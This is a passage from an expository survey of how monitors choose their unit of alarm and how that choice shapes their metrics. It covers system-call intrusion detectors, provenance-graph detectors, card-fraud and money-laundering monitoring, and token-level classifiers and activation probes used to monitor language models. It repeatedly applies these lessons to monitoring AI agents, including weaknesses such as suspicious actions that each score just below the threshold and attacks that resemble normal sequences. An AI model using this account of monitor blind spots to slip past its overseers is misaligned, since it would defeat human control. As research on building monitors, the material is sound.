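A window of six calls slides along this run one call at a time. It stops in five places, two of which show the same sequence, so the normal database contains four:

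- open, read, write, read, write, read
- read, write, read, write, read, write
- write, read, write, read, write, read
- write, read, write, read, write, close

Now the program copies a larger file, which takes 42 calls. All 37 windows in the run are in the database because a longer copy only repeats familiar sequences.

Suppose instead that the 16th call is chmod, which changes a file's permissions, rather than the usual read. Six windows contain this call, the first ending at call 16 and the last at call 21. None is in the database, so each is a *mismatch*.

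A single mismatch may only mean that the training data were incomplete. Stide therefore counts the mismatches among the last 20 windows (the *locality frame*) and raises an alarm whenever the count reaches a threshold between 1 and 20. In the toy run, the count climbs to 6, stays there for 15 windows, and returns to 0 as the mismatches drop out of the frame.

| Threshold | First alarm | Delay after the odd call | Windows flagged |
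|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call 16 | 0 calls | 25 |
| 3 | Call 18 | 2 calls | 21 |
| 6 | Call 21 | 5 calls | 15 |
| 7 or more | None | – | 0 |

A higher threshold delays the alarm, and with any threshold above 6, a single odd call raises no alarm. One odd call can also cause 15 or more flagged windows in a row, so stide's false alarms are far from independent.

### The 1999 comparison

*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared stide with three other methods. Its recordings are *traces*, each listing every system call that one process (a running copy of a program) made from start to finish.

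| Program | Purpose | Normal traces | Average calls per normal trace | Intrusion traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lpr, recorded at MIT | Printing | 2,703 | 1,083 | 1,001 |
| lpr, recorded at the University of New Mexico | Printing | 4,298 | 472 | 1,001 |
| named | Looking up internet names | 27 | 341,873 | 2 |
| xlock | Locking the screen | 72 | 235,247 | 2 |
| login | Logging users in | 12 | 741 | 9 |
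| ps | Listing processes | 24 | 256 | 26 |
| inetd | Starting network services | 3 | 180 | 31 |
| stide | Analyzing traces | 13,726 | 1,138 | 105 |
| sendmail | Handling mail | 71,760 | 620 | 0 |

The four methods differ in how they decide that something is unusual.

- *Stide* treats any sequence missing from the database as a mismatch.
- *T-stide* also treats rare sequences as mismatches, namely those that make up less than 0.001% of the training data.
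- *RIPPER* learns rules that predict the last call in a sequence from the earlier ones. A sequence that breaks a reliable rule is a mismatch.
- A *hidden Markov model* represents the program as moving between unobserved states, each with its own probability of producing each call. It flags single calls that only an improbable move or output could explain, and Warrender and colleagues used it without a locality frame.

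Warrender and colleagues found that stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov model each detected 96.9% of intrusions on average, missing only two login traces, while RIPPER detected 95.3%. They chose the detection thresholds after seeing the results on the same intrusions, so these rates may be too optimistic for new attacks. The hidden Markov model had the best accuracy on average, but training it on the largest data set took about two months, while the other methods took a few hours. False-alarm rates varied more between programs than between methods. Warrender and colleagues concluded that choosing what to observe matters more than choosing how to model it.

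### Detections per intrusion, false alarms per decision

Warrender and colleagues counted an intrusion as detected if the alarm signal crossed the threshold anywhere in it. The attack on lpr consists of 1,001 print jobs, each with its own trace, so a detector could flag one job, miss the other 1,000, and still score 100% on that attack.

The false-alarm rate was the share of decisions on normal traces that raised an alarm, where each decision covered a window of calls, or a single call for the hidden Markov model. This rate therefore has different units from the detection rate, and computing precision from the two requires knowing how many decisions the detector makes for each real intrusion.

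False alarms need a finer unit than the trace because a program that runs for days can cause many of them, and a single verdict on the whole trace would hide all but one. The normal test data for xlock, for example, are one trace of 16 million calls, so its false-alarm rate per trace could only be 0% or 100%. Detections need a coarser unit than the window because most of the windows inside an attack are normal. If testers labeled every window in an attack trace as malicious, even a perfect detector would seem to miss most of them.

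A typical trace is very roughly 1,000 calls long, so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces about one false alarm per trace on average. Warrender and colleagues considered this roughly equivalent to flagging every trace, and concluded that a practical rate must be well below one in 1,000. The conversion formula for independent errors puts the share of traces flagged at 63%, and clustering would make it smaller. For the single xlock trace, the same rate means 16,000 false flags.

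The comparison also favors the hidden Markov model, because one misplaced call affects only one of its decisions but several of stide's. Warrender and colleagues considered counting each unbroken burst of mismatches as one false alarm, much as the road-scene benchmark counts connected regions. They rejected the idea because no one can say how many bursts a trace could have contained, so a percentage would have no denominator. Counting bursts per day would avoid that problem, but the count would depend on how busy the computer is.

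They also considered scoring whole traces by comparing each trace's *histogram*, which records how often each short sequence occurs, with the histograms of normal runs. They didn't test this method because the histogram isn't complete until the program ends, by which time an attack may have succeeded. They also doubted that it would be precise enough to distinguish intrusive runs of a program from normal ones.

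### What the rates mean in practice

Hofmeyr and colleagues had earlier measured false alarms on real printing at MIT, where they recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers over two weeks. After training on 700 jobs, their detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training data cut this to about one a day. When trained on the 700 earliest jobs, the detector raised only six false alarms. Three of these came from a computer that was missing a file needed for printing, which an administrator would probably want to know about even though it wasn't an attack.

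The rate per day can be high even when the rate per call is tiny. Inoue and Somayaji's *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (2007) retested the named recordings and converted the results to daily rates. Its "full sequence" method looks up exact sequences, as stide does. "Lookahead pairs", the method of the 1996 paper, only checks whether each earlier call in the window has previously occurred at the same distance from the current call.

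| Window length | Full sequences, false alarms per call | Full sequences, per day | Lookahead pairs, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 28,000 | 9.07 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1 in 7,400 | 34.24 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1 in 830 | 307.33 | 3.85 |

These figures are for one program. Longer windows usually mean fewer decisions, but here the number stays the same because a new, overlapping window ends at every call. Each decision becomes harder as the window grows, because a longer sequence can vary in more ways and is less likely to be in the training data.

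Lookahead pairs cause fewer false alarms than exact sequence matching because they accept many combinations of system calls that never occurred in training. With a window of six calls, the database for the DNS server `named` accepts about 9.4 million different sequences, compared with 958 for the exact method. Accepting more sequences also makes the method less sensitive to some attacks. Attacks whose sequences resemble normal ones can escape any detector that reads only short windows.

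Testers can also count both kinds of errors in the same large unit. Ghosh and Schwartzbard (2000), in *Analyzing the Performance of Program Behavior Profiling for Intrusion Detection*, did this with user sessions from a DARPA evaluation. Their detector builds up to a session in steps:

1. It looks up each short sequence of recorded events in a database for the program.
2. It flags a window if the share of unknown sequences in it exceeds a threshold.
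3. It scores each program run by the share of its windows that it flagged.
4. It gives the session the score of its most anomalous program run, and flags the session if that score exceeds another threshold.

Ghosh and Schwartzbard used windows to avoid diluting a short attack over an entire run. Sequences of six events and windows of 20 sequences worked best. They measured performance by the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The best result, 0.91, came from flagging a window if it contained even one unknown sequence. Flagging a window only when more than 20% of its sequences were unknown reduced the area to 0.85, so the stricter threshold discarded useful evidence on these data. In both cases, the detector raised an alarm about a session only when a large enough share of its windows were flagged.

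### Slowing a process instead of stopping it

A detector that scores every system call can respond within moments, but each score is weak evidence. Killing a program because of one unfamiliar sequence would often interrupt legitimate work. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes pH, a Linux extension that monitors every process and slows down those that behave unusually, in proportion to the evidence.

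pH uses lookahead pairs and a locality frame of 128 calls. If *c* of the last 128 calls were anomalous, and *c* is at least 1, it delays each new call by

delay = *f* × 2^*c*,

where the user sets the factor *f*. Somayaji and Forrest used four hundredths of a second in their tests. One recent anomaly then delays each call by 0.08 seconds, four delay it by 0.64 seconds, and ten delay it by 41 seconds. The delay applies to every call the process makes, whether or not that call is itself unusual. It ends when the anomalies have left the frame. A single false alarm thus costs the process about ten seconds, spread over 128 calls, while a burst practically stops it.

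Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks. Delays alone stopped an attack through sendmail, in which one process produced 47 anomalies and the delays lasted at least two hours. Delays slowed two attacks on a remote-login program but didn't stop them. pH stopped both when it also blocked the suspicious process from starting another program.

The delays sometimes caused problems in daily use. Small programs that displayed the time or battery level were among the first to slow down, because they repeated the same calls until the user moved a window or changed desktops. Delaying the program that controls the screen could freeze the user's whole session. Frequent false alarms are tolerable only if the response does little harm to the particular process it affects.

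An agent monitor could follow the same principle by pausing the agent briefly after one odd action and for longer after several. But a pause helps only if something happens during it that could change the outcome, such as a review by a person or by a slower, more accurate monitor. It also can't undo actions the agent has already completed.

### Provenance graphs

A locality frame can only connect events that are close together in time, but the steps of an intrusion can be hours or days apart and linked only by a shared file.

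A *provenance graph* records such connections. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are the events between them. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web server that receives a request from an internet address, opens a page, reads it, sends it to that address and closes the file. These events produce three nodes and five edges. If another program changes the page later, the new edge connects to the same file node, however much time has passed.

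Detectors learn what such graphs look like in normal use and flag deviations, but they differ in what an alarm names.

- *Whole graph.* Unicorn condenses a long-running graph into compact summaries that it updates as events arrive, as Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, describe it. It judges the graph as a whole, so an alarm means that something on the machine is wrong, and the analyst has to search the graph for it.
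- *Time window.* *Kairos* (2023) introduced a detector of the same name that scores each event as it appears, by comparing the recent behavior of the two nodes involved with normal patterns. At regular intervals it connects highly anomalous events and draws a small summary graph of the suspected attack. Its scoring unit is the event, but its alarm unit is a stretch of time. The summary graph gives the analyst a place to start.
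- *Node.* ThreaTrace and Flash flag individual nodes, such as one process or one file. This should leave the analyst with the least to read, but only if the flagged nodes really belong to the attack.

A time-window alarm can't come until the detector has analyzed the window, even if it immediately gave the decisive event a high score. Node alarms can in principle come sooner, but re-evaluating the graph after every new event is too slow for many machines at once, according to *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025).

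### How many nodes an attack contains

Published results for many of these detectors are nearly perfect, most often on data from DARPA exercises in which a team attacked computers during about two weeks of simulated office work. Jiang and colleagues argue that the results depended on generous definitions of a malicious node. They searched the data and accompanying documents by hand for the nodes directly involved in each attack, then compared their count with the counts from earlier labeling methods.

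- The *neighborhood* method, used for ThreaTrace and Flash, labels every node within two steps of an attack node as malicious.
- The *batch* method, used for Kairos, labels every node that was active in the same batch of events.
- The *source* method, used for a detector called R-CAID, labels the node where the attack began and everything descended from it.

In the table, E3 and E5 are two of the exercises, and the other names identify the monitored systems.

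| Data set | All nodes in test data | Neighborhood | Batch | Source | Directly involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3-CADETS | 268,153 | 12,852 | 4,929 | 2,062 | 68 |
| E3-THEIA | 699,295 | 25,362 | 51,098 | 35,794 | 118 |
| E3-CLEARSCOPE | 111,394 | 32,451 | 8,727 | 2,750 | 41 |
| E5-CADETS | 3,111,378 | 20,524 | 717,783 | 401,065 | 123 |
| E5-THEIA | 747,452 | 162,724 | 61,368 | 9,374 | 69 |
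| E5-CLEARSCOPE | 150,725 | 48,488 | 8,636 | 1,020 | 51 |

The columns also give a rough idea of the analyst's workload. On E3-CADETS, an alarm on the whole graph leaves 268,153 nodes to search. A detector that marked exactly the batch-labeled nodes would score perfectly against those labels and still leave 4,929 nodes, of which at most 68, or 1.4%, are directly involved in the attack. With the neighborhood labels, at most 0.5% of the marked nodes are directly involved. On E5-CADETS, the batch method labels 23% of all nodes as malicious.

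Jiang and colleagues call what is missing *quality of attribution*, meaning how little work an analyst needs to do to interpret an alarm, find the cause of the attack and dismiss false alarms. A small alarm unit can still score badly on it. ThreaTrace, for example, flags single nodes, but the neighborhood method gives credit for thousands of nodes around them.

### Credit for neighbors

The scoring method can have a very large effect on precision. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) scores 994 ThreaTrace alarms on E3-CADETS in four ways. "Strict" scoring counts an alarm as correct only if the flagged node itself has a malicious label. The alternative gives credit for labeled nodes within two steps of an alarm and ignores false alarms within two steps of a labeled node.

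| Labels | Strict precision | Precision with neighborhood credit |
|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's own (12,852 nodes) | 7 of 994, or 0.7% | 12,847 of 13,690, or 93.8% |
| Orthrus (46 nodes) | 9 of 994, or 0.9% | 26 of 704, or 3.7% |

With neighborhood credit, the 994 alarms count as 12,847 correct detections. Most of the detections counted in the 93.8% were never alarms, so it isn't the share of alarms that are correct. Point adjustment inflates time-series scores in the same way.

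Under strict scoring, ThreaTrace's precision is almost the same with either set of labels, but it does worse than chance on its own labels and far better than chance on the Orthrus labels. Its own labels cover 3.6% of the 357,173 nodes it scored, so 994 random alarms would hit about 36 labeled nodes, while ThreaTrace's alarms hit seven. The Orthrus labels cover so few nodes that random alarms would usually hit none, and ThreaTrace's nine hits are about 70 times what chance would produce. ThreaTrace did find part of the attack, but an analyst would have had to check about 110 alarms for each correct one.

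Exact labels can be disputed too. Moon and colleagues count 46 malicious nodes in the Orthrus labels for E3-CADETS, while Jiang and colleagues' presentation lists 68. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports finding malicious nodes that the Orthrus labels had missed. Detectors such as Orthrus had already flagged many of them, so some apparent false alarms were correct. These differences don't affect the main point, since the older methods labeled tens or hundreds of times as many nodes.

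### Orthrus and simpler detectors

Jiang and colleagues built Orthrus to produce fewer and more useful node alarms. It learns to predict the type of each event, such as a read or a write, from the two nodes involved and their recent activity. The prediction error is the event's anomaly score, and a node's score is the highest among its events. Orthrus selects the nodes that score higher than anything in a set of normal data, splits them into two groups and reports only the more anomalous group. It then traces the connections around these nodes to reconstruct the attack.

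Even without its last step, reconstruction, Orthrus flagged at least one node in every attack across six DARPA data sets, with fewer false alarms than the five detectors it was compared with. Jiang and colleagues report that Orthrus reduces the number of nodes an analyst must inspect by several orders of magnitude. Reconstruction recovers more of the attack's nodes while keeping false alarms low.

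*Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt eight detectors in a common framework and found nine shortcomings, including that most detectors' alarms were too coarse. The paper's own detector, Velox, omits the part of Orthrus that gathers information from neighboring nodes. It predicts each event's type using only text such as file paths, commands and network addresses. This simple neural network had the best detection results on five of seven DARPA data sets, so finer alarms evidently don't require a more complex model.

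Their main measure, *attack detection precision*, follows the convention of the 1999 comparison. It counts an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of its nodes, and measures precision over individual nodes. The score is the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks detected against precision, so a detector scores 1 if it finds every attack with no false alarms. Bilot and Pasquier justify this emphasis on precision by arguing that a practical detector should find every attack with few false alarms but needn't flag every node in an attack.

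The published scores are still too high, for a reason unrelated to granularity. Moon and colleagues found that the released code for Orthrus and Velox uses results on the test attacks to choose which saved version of the model to report. When they used the final version instead, attack detection precision fell by 0.16 to 0.33 in the four configurations they tested. The ranking of the detectors didn't change.

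### Thresholds for nodes that live a long time

Orthrus and Velox both set their threshold at the highest score among the nodes in a set of normal validation data. Moon and colleagues worked out what this implies for false alarms. Suppose there are *N* validation nodes, and their scores follow the same distribution as those of normal nodes in later use. A new normal node is then equally likely to have any rank among the *N* + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(*N* + 1). Among *M* new normal nodes, the expected number of false alarms is

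*M* / (*N* + 1).

The amount of validation data available determines this rate, rather than a deliberate choice. When Moon and colleagues kept only a sample of the validation data for one model on CADETS, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its test scores stayed the same.

Nodes also vary in how much behavior they cover. One process may make ten calls and another ten million, and because a node's score is a maximum, the busier process has more chances of a high score. A threshold set on one day of data may therefore be too low for a month of data. An agent monitor that scored each file or tool by its most suspicious use would have the same problem.

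### Noticing an attack and reconstructing it

One correctly flagged node is enough to alert an analyst, but it may not be enough to show what the attacker did. Guerra and colleagues therefore tested several detectors on four E3 data sets, counting only processes, and measured both whether each one detected the attack and how well it ranked and recovered the attack's processes. Several detected attacks but found too few of the processes involved to support an investigation.

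Guerra and colleagues also tried a simple detector that flagged any program name or path that had not appeared in training. It matched or beat the learned detectors on the main measures at a fixed threshold. The attacks in these data sets often involve unfamiliar names, so a detector that scores well by noticing them may not have learned how events are connected. On THEIA, where the recorded names and commands are most complete, their own larger model recovered clearly more of the attack's processes than the other learned detectors.

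## Payment fraud: transactions, cards, accounts and networks

A bank has to accept or refuse a card payment within moments, but much of the evidence of fraud is in the card's earlier payments. Fraud monitors therefore usually score one payment at a time, using the card's history as context. Investigators then review cards rather than individual payments, and the search for money laundering extends to accounts and networks of accounts at different banks.

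### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical system, modeled on one that a payment company uses every day. It has five layers:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card. An online payment needs an answer within a few milliseconds.
2. *Blocking rules* refuse obvious frauds, using only the information in the payment request. They have to be very precise, because every false alarm turns away a genuine customer.
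3. *Scoring rules*, which experts write by hand, compare the authorized payment with the card's history. One might give a high score to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent.
4. A trained classifier estimates the probability of fraud from the same information.
5. Investigators call the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and block any card that a thief has used.

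The third layer is the first to use the history, and it runs after the company has authorized the payment. An alarm at that point is too late to stop that payment but can prevent the next one. Newer models can use the history sooner. *TREASURE* (2025) presents a model from Visa that uses up to 512 past payments, more than two years' worth for most cardholders, and is fast enough to process payments in real time.

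### Six ordinary payments

Suppose a cardholder makes about four payments a day, and has never made more than three in an hour or spent more than €200 in an hour. One evening, the card makes these payments:

| Time | Purchase | Amount | Payments in the last hour | Total in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:02 | Phone credit | €25 | 1 | €25 |
| 18:11 | Groceries | €60 | 2 | €85 |
| 18:19 | Headphones | €85 | 3 | €170 |
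| 18:31 | Gift card | €50 | 4 | €220 |
| 18:40 | Train ticket | €70 | 5 | €290 |
| 18:52 | Clothes | €90 | 6 | €380 |

None of the six purchases is unusual on its own, so a monitor that checks each one separately misses fraud that is spread across them. If the monitor also uses the last two columns, it can flag the fourth payment, when both values exceed the cardholder's previous maximums. By then the thief has spent €170.

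Whitrow and colleagues proposed adding such columns in 2009, under the name *transaction aggregation*. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016), in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*, give the formulas. For each new payment, let *S* be the set of payments by the same customer within the last *t* hours, including the new one. The monitor then computes

count = |*S*| and total = Σ amounts in *S*,

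and gives both numbers to the classifier along with the details of the payment itself. It can also restrict *S* to payments of the same type, in the same country or to the same group of merchants. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues combine these conditions, for example by counting only payments of the same type in the same country. Three online purchases from abroad may be unremarkable among all of a customer's payments but stand out if the customer has never bought anything there.

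The monitor still scores and flags single payments, so the bank can refuse one without waiting for the hour to end.

### Choosing the window

Whitrow and colleagues used windows of 24, 60 and 168 hours. A long window gives a steadier picture of the customer's habits, but a newly stolen card takes longer to stand out because the old payments outnumber the new ones.

Suppose the cardholder's four payments a day arrive at random, so that the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its average. The monitor raises an alarm when the count is at least three standard deviations above average. If the cardholder's own payments are at their average when the theft begins, the thief gets this far:

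| Window | Usual count | Count that raises an alarm | Thief's payment that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 | 10 | 6th |
| 60 hours | 10 | 20 | 10th |
| 168 hours | 28 | 44 | 16th |

The long window is better at detecting slow fraud. Three extra payments a day raise the 24-hour count only to about seven, which never triggers an alarm, while the weekly count reaches 44 on the sixth day. A monitor can also use several windows at once.

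Lim, Sachan and Thing (2014), in *Conditional Weighted Transaction Aggregation for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested windows of one to seven days on simulated card accounts and got the best results with three to five days. They also tried giving recent payments more weight by multiplying each payment's amount by *d* − *a*, where *d* is the window length in days and *a* is the number of days between that payment and the latest one. A payment's influence then fades gradually instead of ending abruptly at the edge of the window.

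They measured cost as Whitrow and colleagues had. Every alarm costs 1, for the work of checking it, and every missed fraud costs 100. They then divided the total by the highest possible cost. The table gives the results, in thousandths, for a population with equal numbers of low, medium and high spenders.

| Classifier | Single payments only | With totals | With time-weighted totals |
|---|---|---|---|
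| Random forest | 27.3 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| AdaBoost | 43.6 | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Logistic regression | 40.2 | 36.3 | 33.2 |
| Nearest neighbors | 46.0 | 50.8 | 47.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 71.0 | 102.7 | 81.7 |

Totals cut costs by 22% for the random forest, the best classifier, but made two other classifiers worse. Naive Bayes probably does worse because it treats features as independent, whereas a total depends partly on the payment it includes. Weighting the totals by time helped most with the classifiers that plain totals made worse, and made almost no difference to the random forest. Each simulated population had only 200 accounts, and Lim and colleagues invented the thieves' spending habits, so the best window for real cards may be quite different.

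### Models that read sequences and networks

A model that takes individual payments as input doesn't depend on one fixed window, because it can in principle learn how much an older payment matters. Visa's model learned from six billion card payments to predict the details of each cardholder's next one, according to *CADENCE* (2026), which reviews such models.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) also uses the network around the card. Its model combines the sequence of past payments, the details of the current one, and the relationships between accounts and other things involved in payments. In live use, it reduced the loss rate by 37.88% compared with another model, XGB-Online, when both were allowed an intervention rate of 0.5%, most likely one payment in 200. Because the result measures losses, the improvement could come from catching more frauds or more expensive ones. The result also doesn't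 show how much the network contributed, since the model differs from XGB-Online in other ways.

The equal intervention rate makes the comparison fair. Almost any monitor can catch more fraud by raising more alarms.

### A fixed number of cards a day

When people check the alarms, the limit is usually the number of cases they can investigate. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* explains that calling cardholders takes time and that a bank has a limited number of investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that their partner's team could check 100 cards a day. Their larger data set contains over 54 million online payments from ten months, or about 180,000 a day, and roughly 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent.

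With such an *alarm budget*, it matters little how the monitor ranks the other payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore measure *card precision*:

card precision = fraudulent cards found / *k*,

where *k* is the number of cards that the investigators check that day. If 40 of 100 checked cards turn out to be stolen, card precision is 40%.

On a day with only 50 fraudulent cards, a perfect monitor could score only 50%. Dividing each day's score by the highest possible score for that day makes the comparison between days fairer. Finding 40 of the 50 cards then scores 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. This adjusted score is useful only in hindsight, because the bank doesn't know on the day itself how many cards were fraudulent.

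The choice of measure changes which monitor looks best. The next table compares classifiers trained on different data. "Feedback" means payments that investigators recently checked, and "delayed labels" are outcomes that become available a week later. The last column is the probability that the classifier ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment.

| Training data | Precision by payment | Precision by card | Ranking of all payments |
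|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Feedback and delayed labels, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Two classifiers, one for each source, averaged | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| All recent payments, with labels no bank would have yet | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |

The classifier trained on unrealistically complete labels ranks all payments best, and the one trained only on feedback ranks them worst. Investigators would still find more stolen cards with the feedback-trained classifier. Feedback consists of suspicious cards, so a classifier trained on it learns to distinguish frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds, which are the cases at the top of the list.

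A fixed budget has a drawback when misbehavior is rare, because the monitor fills the list every day, even when little has happened. Card precision rose and fell with the number of fraudulent cards and was highest in the month with the most. Ranking a whole day's payments is also a simplification. Real systems usually raise alarms as payments arrive, so they need a threshold that produces about the right number of cases.

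### Turning several alarms into one case

When investigators call a cardholder, they check all recent payments on the card. Several alarms on the same card therefore require only one call, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues count them as one alarm.

Suppose the ten most suspicious payments of the day are six from stolen card A, two from stolen card B, and one each from cards C and D, which were not stolen. Precision by payment is 8/10, or 80%. Precision by card is 2/4, or 50%, because the eight correct alarms lead to only two stolen cards. If the team can check ten cards, it continues down the list until it has six more. Those cards are less suspicious, which is another reason precision by card is so much lower in the table.

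Merging saves work and loses little information, since the case file still lists every flagged payment. It also makes exact localization less important, because an alarm on any one of card A's payments is enough for the investigator to find the others, including those the monitor missed. *FAA Framework* (2025) proposes that a language model take over part of the investigation, starting from one suspicious payment and gathering the evidence for the case.

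But merging happens after scoring, so it can't help detect a card whose payments all rank just too low to make the list. If six payments each rank around 150th, nobody checks the card. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest a scoring rule for such cards, or a feature that records the scores of recent payments. Monitors that score several agent actions together address the same weakness.

Blocking the card also complicates testing. In practice, the card is blocked after the first correct alarm, which ends the theft. Historical data, however, contain all the later frauds, and a classifier could find those just by recognizing the card number. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore removed the card number from the features. Recorded agent episodes have a similar problem if they include later actions that the monitor would have prevented by stopping the agent at its first bad action.

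Other researchers count money instead of cards. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues define *savings* as

(money in the frauds caught − cost per alarm × number of alarms) / money in all frauds.

If a monitor catches a €900 fraud, misses a €100 one and raises 50 alarms that cost €2 each, its savings are the €900 it caught minus €100 for the alarms, or 80% of the €1,000 of fraud, although it found only half of the frauds. Large frauds dominate this measure as large objects dominate pixel scores, but larger frauds also do more harm. On real European card data, adding features for the customer's usual payment times increased savings by 13% on average. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object that classifiers trained to minimize such costs tend to raise false alarms rather than miss frauds, and so may produce more alarms than investigators can use.

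### Adding up a day's cash

Money launderers often own the accounts they use, so no cardholder will report the payments. A single payment may reveal even less than it does in card fraud.

US banks must report large cash transactions, but checking each transaction alone would miss a large sum split into several parts. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately, across all its domestic branches. For example, one customer's cash deposits of $4,000, $3,500 and $3,000 at three branches on the same business day count as one transaction of $10,500.

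The unit is now a person's cash in one direction on one business day at one bank. This fixed window separates transactions on either side of a day's end, which a sliding window would join, and a bank can't add up cash that it doesn't know about. A separate section forbids anyone to structure transactions to evade the reports (GPO, 2013). That ban depends on the person's purpose rather than on a daily total.

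### What a payment network adds to a bank's own view

Laundering schemes often pass money through accounts at several banks. Each bank sees only its own customers, but the operator of a payment system sees the transfers between banks. In 2025 *Project Hertha*, run by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested how much this wider view would help.

The project team used artificial data because no suitable real data existed. Generative models trained on anonymized bank records and guided by British statistics produced 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks and 308 million transactions over one year. The team then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, including one in which many accounts send money to a single account and another in which money passes through other accounts and returns to where it started.

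The monitors flagged accounts, about 1% of which were illicit, compared with only 0.04% of transactions, so the base rate was about 25 times higher for accounts. Each bank's monitor had full data about its own customers, while the payment system's monitor had only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and coded identifiers for the two accounts.

The table gives the share of illicit accounts found when each monitor flagged 1% of accounts. The last three of the ten types were "new", meaning that the monitors' training data contained no examples of them.

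| Schemes | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The wider view was worse on its own because the payment system had so little data on each account. Combined with the banks' data, it increased the number of illicit accounts found by 12%, and by 26% for new types. It helped most with schemes that involved many accounts at different banks, and much less with those that used few accounts or relied partly on cash.

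The project team got considerably better results by letting each bank's model learn when to rely on the payment system's score than by combining the two monitors' scores with a simple rule. The best simple rule was to take the higher score. A wider monitor may therefore be more useful as context for a narrower one than as a separate source of alarms.

False alarms limit all of these results. Since the monitors flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, roughly half of the flags were wrong even in the best case. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of its flags were wrong. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of its flags were wrong. The BIS Innovation Hub calls these figures false-positive rates, but they are shares of flags, not of legitimate accounts. The 500 accounts were the top 0.2%, so the 25 wrong flags among them were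 false alarms on only about 0.01% of all accounts.

The improvement is modest, and it depends on schemes that the project team designed from published reports and expert advice. The data contain no business accounts, whose ordinary payments might look more like laundering. The score counts accounts rather than schemes. With about nine illicit accounts per scheme, a monitor could detect most schemes while missing half of the accounts, or find every account in some schemes and none in others.

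### What agent monitors lack

Fraud teams get a label for nearly every payment. Cardholders dispute payments they didn't make, which can lead to a *chargeback*, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. After about a month, the bank assumes that undisputed payments were genuine. Some of these labels are wrong, but the larger of the two card data sets contains more than 100,000 known frauds. By contrast, few people review everything an agent did for them and dispute the actions they didn't want.

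In Project Hertha, monitors trained on labeled cases found 39% of illicit accounts, while those that looked for unusual accounts without labeled examples found 6%. Between 92% and 95% of the unlabeled method's flags were wrong, because most rare behavior is legal. Even when the schemes were of a new type, monitors trained on old types found 31%, compared with 5% for the unlabeled method. An agent monitor with few confirmed cases of misbehavior may therefore raise many false alarms about actions that are merely rare.

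Card losses are also mostly refundable, and the amount is known. A bank can let three suspicious payments through, refuse the fourth and refund the customer €170. Waiting for several suspicious actions would also work for an agent that grants too many goodwill credits, since the company can reverse them. But the monitor has to raise the alarm before the first bad action if an agent might delete a customer's only copy of a file.

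## Flagging tokens: streaming classifiers and activation probes

A language model writes its output one token at a time, so a monitor can score each token as it appears and stop the model mid-sentence. Monitors that score larger units can't raise an alarm as early. AI companies mainly use token-level monitors on chatbots to block answers that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer.

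Token-level monitors have two main designs. A *streaming classifier* is a second language model that reads the text while the first one writes it. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the first model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Because the model has to compute these anyway, a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. But only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe.

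### From one label to a score at every token

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the output as the model generates it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

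Each training output has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. The output classifier learns to predict this label from the first token, from the first two tokens, and so on. Its score at token *t* therefore estimates the probability that the complete output will be harmful, given the text so far. The system stops the output as soon as a score exceeds a threshold.

The training procedure adds up the prediction errors at all tokens. The prediction at token *t* is

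(1 − ω) × *s*(*t*) + ω × (highest score so far),

where *s*(*t*) is the classifier's score at that token. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first every token counts separately, which keeps the training stable. Later, a single high score fixes the prediction for the rest of the text. If a harmless answer gets the scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the prediction stays at 0.9 after the second token, so the false alarm adds to the error at every later token too. This matches real use, because the system can't take back a stop.

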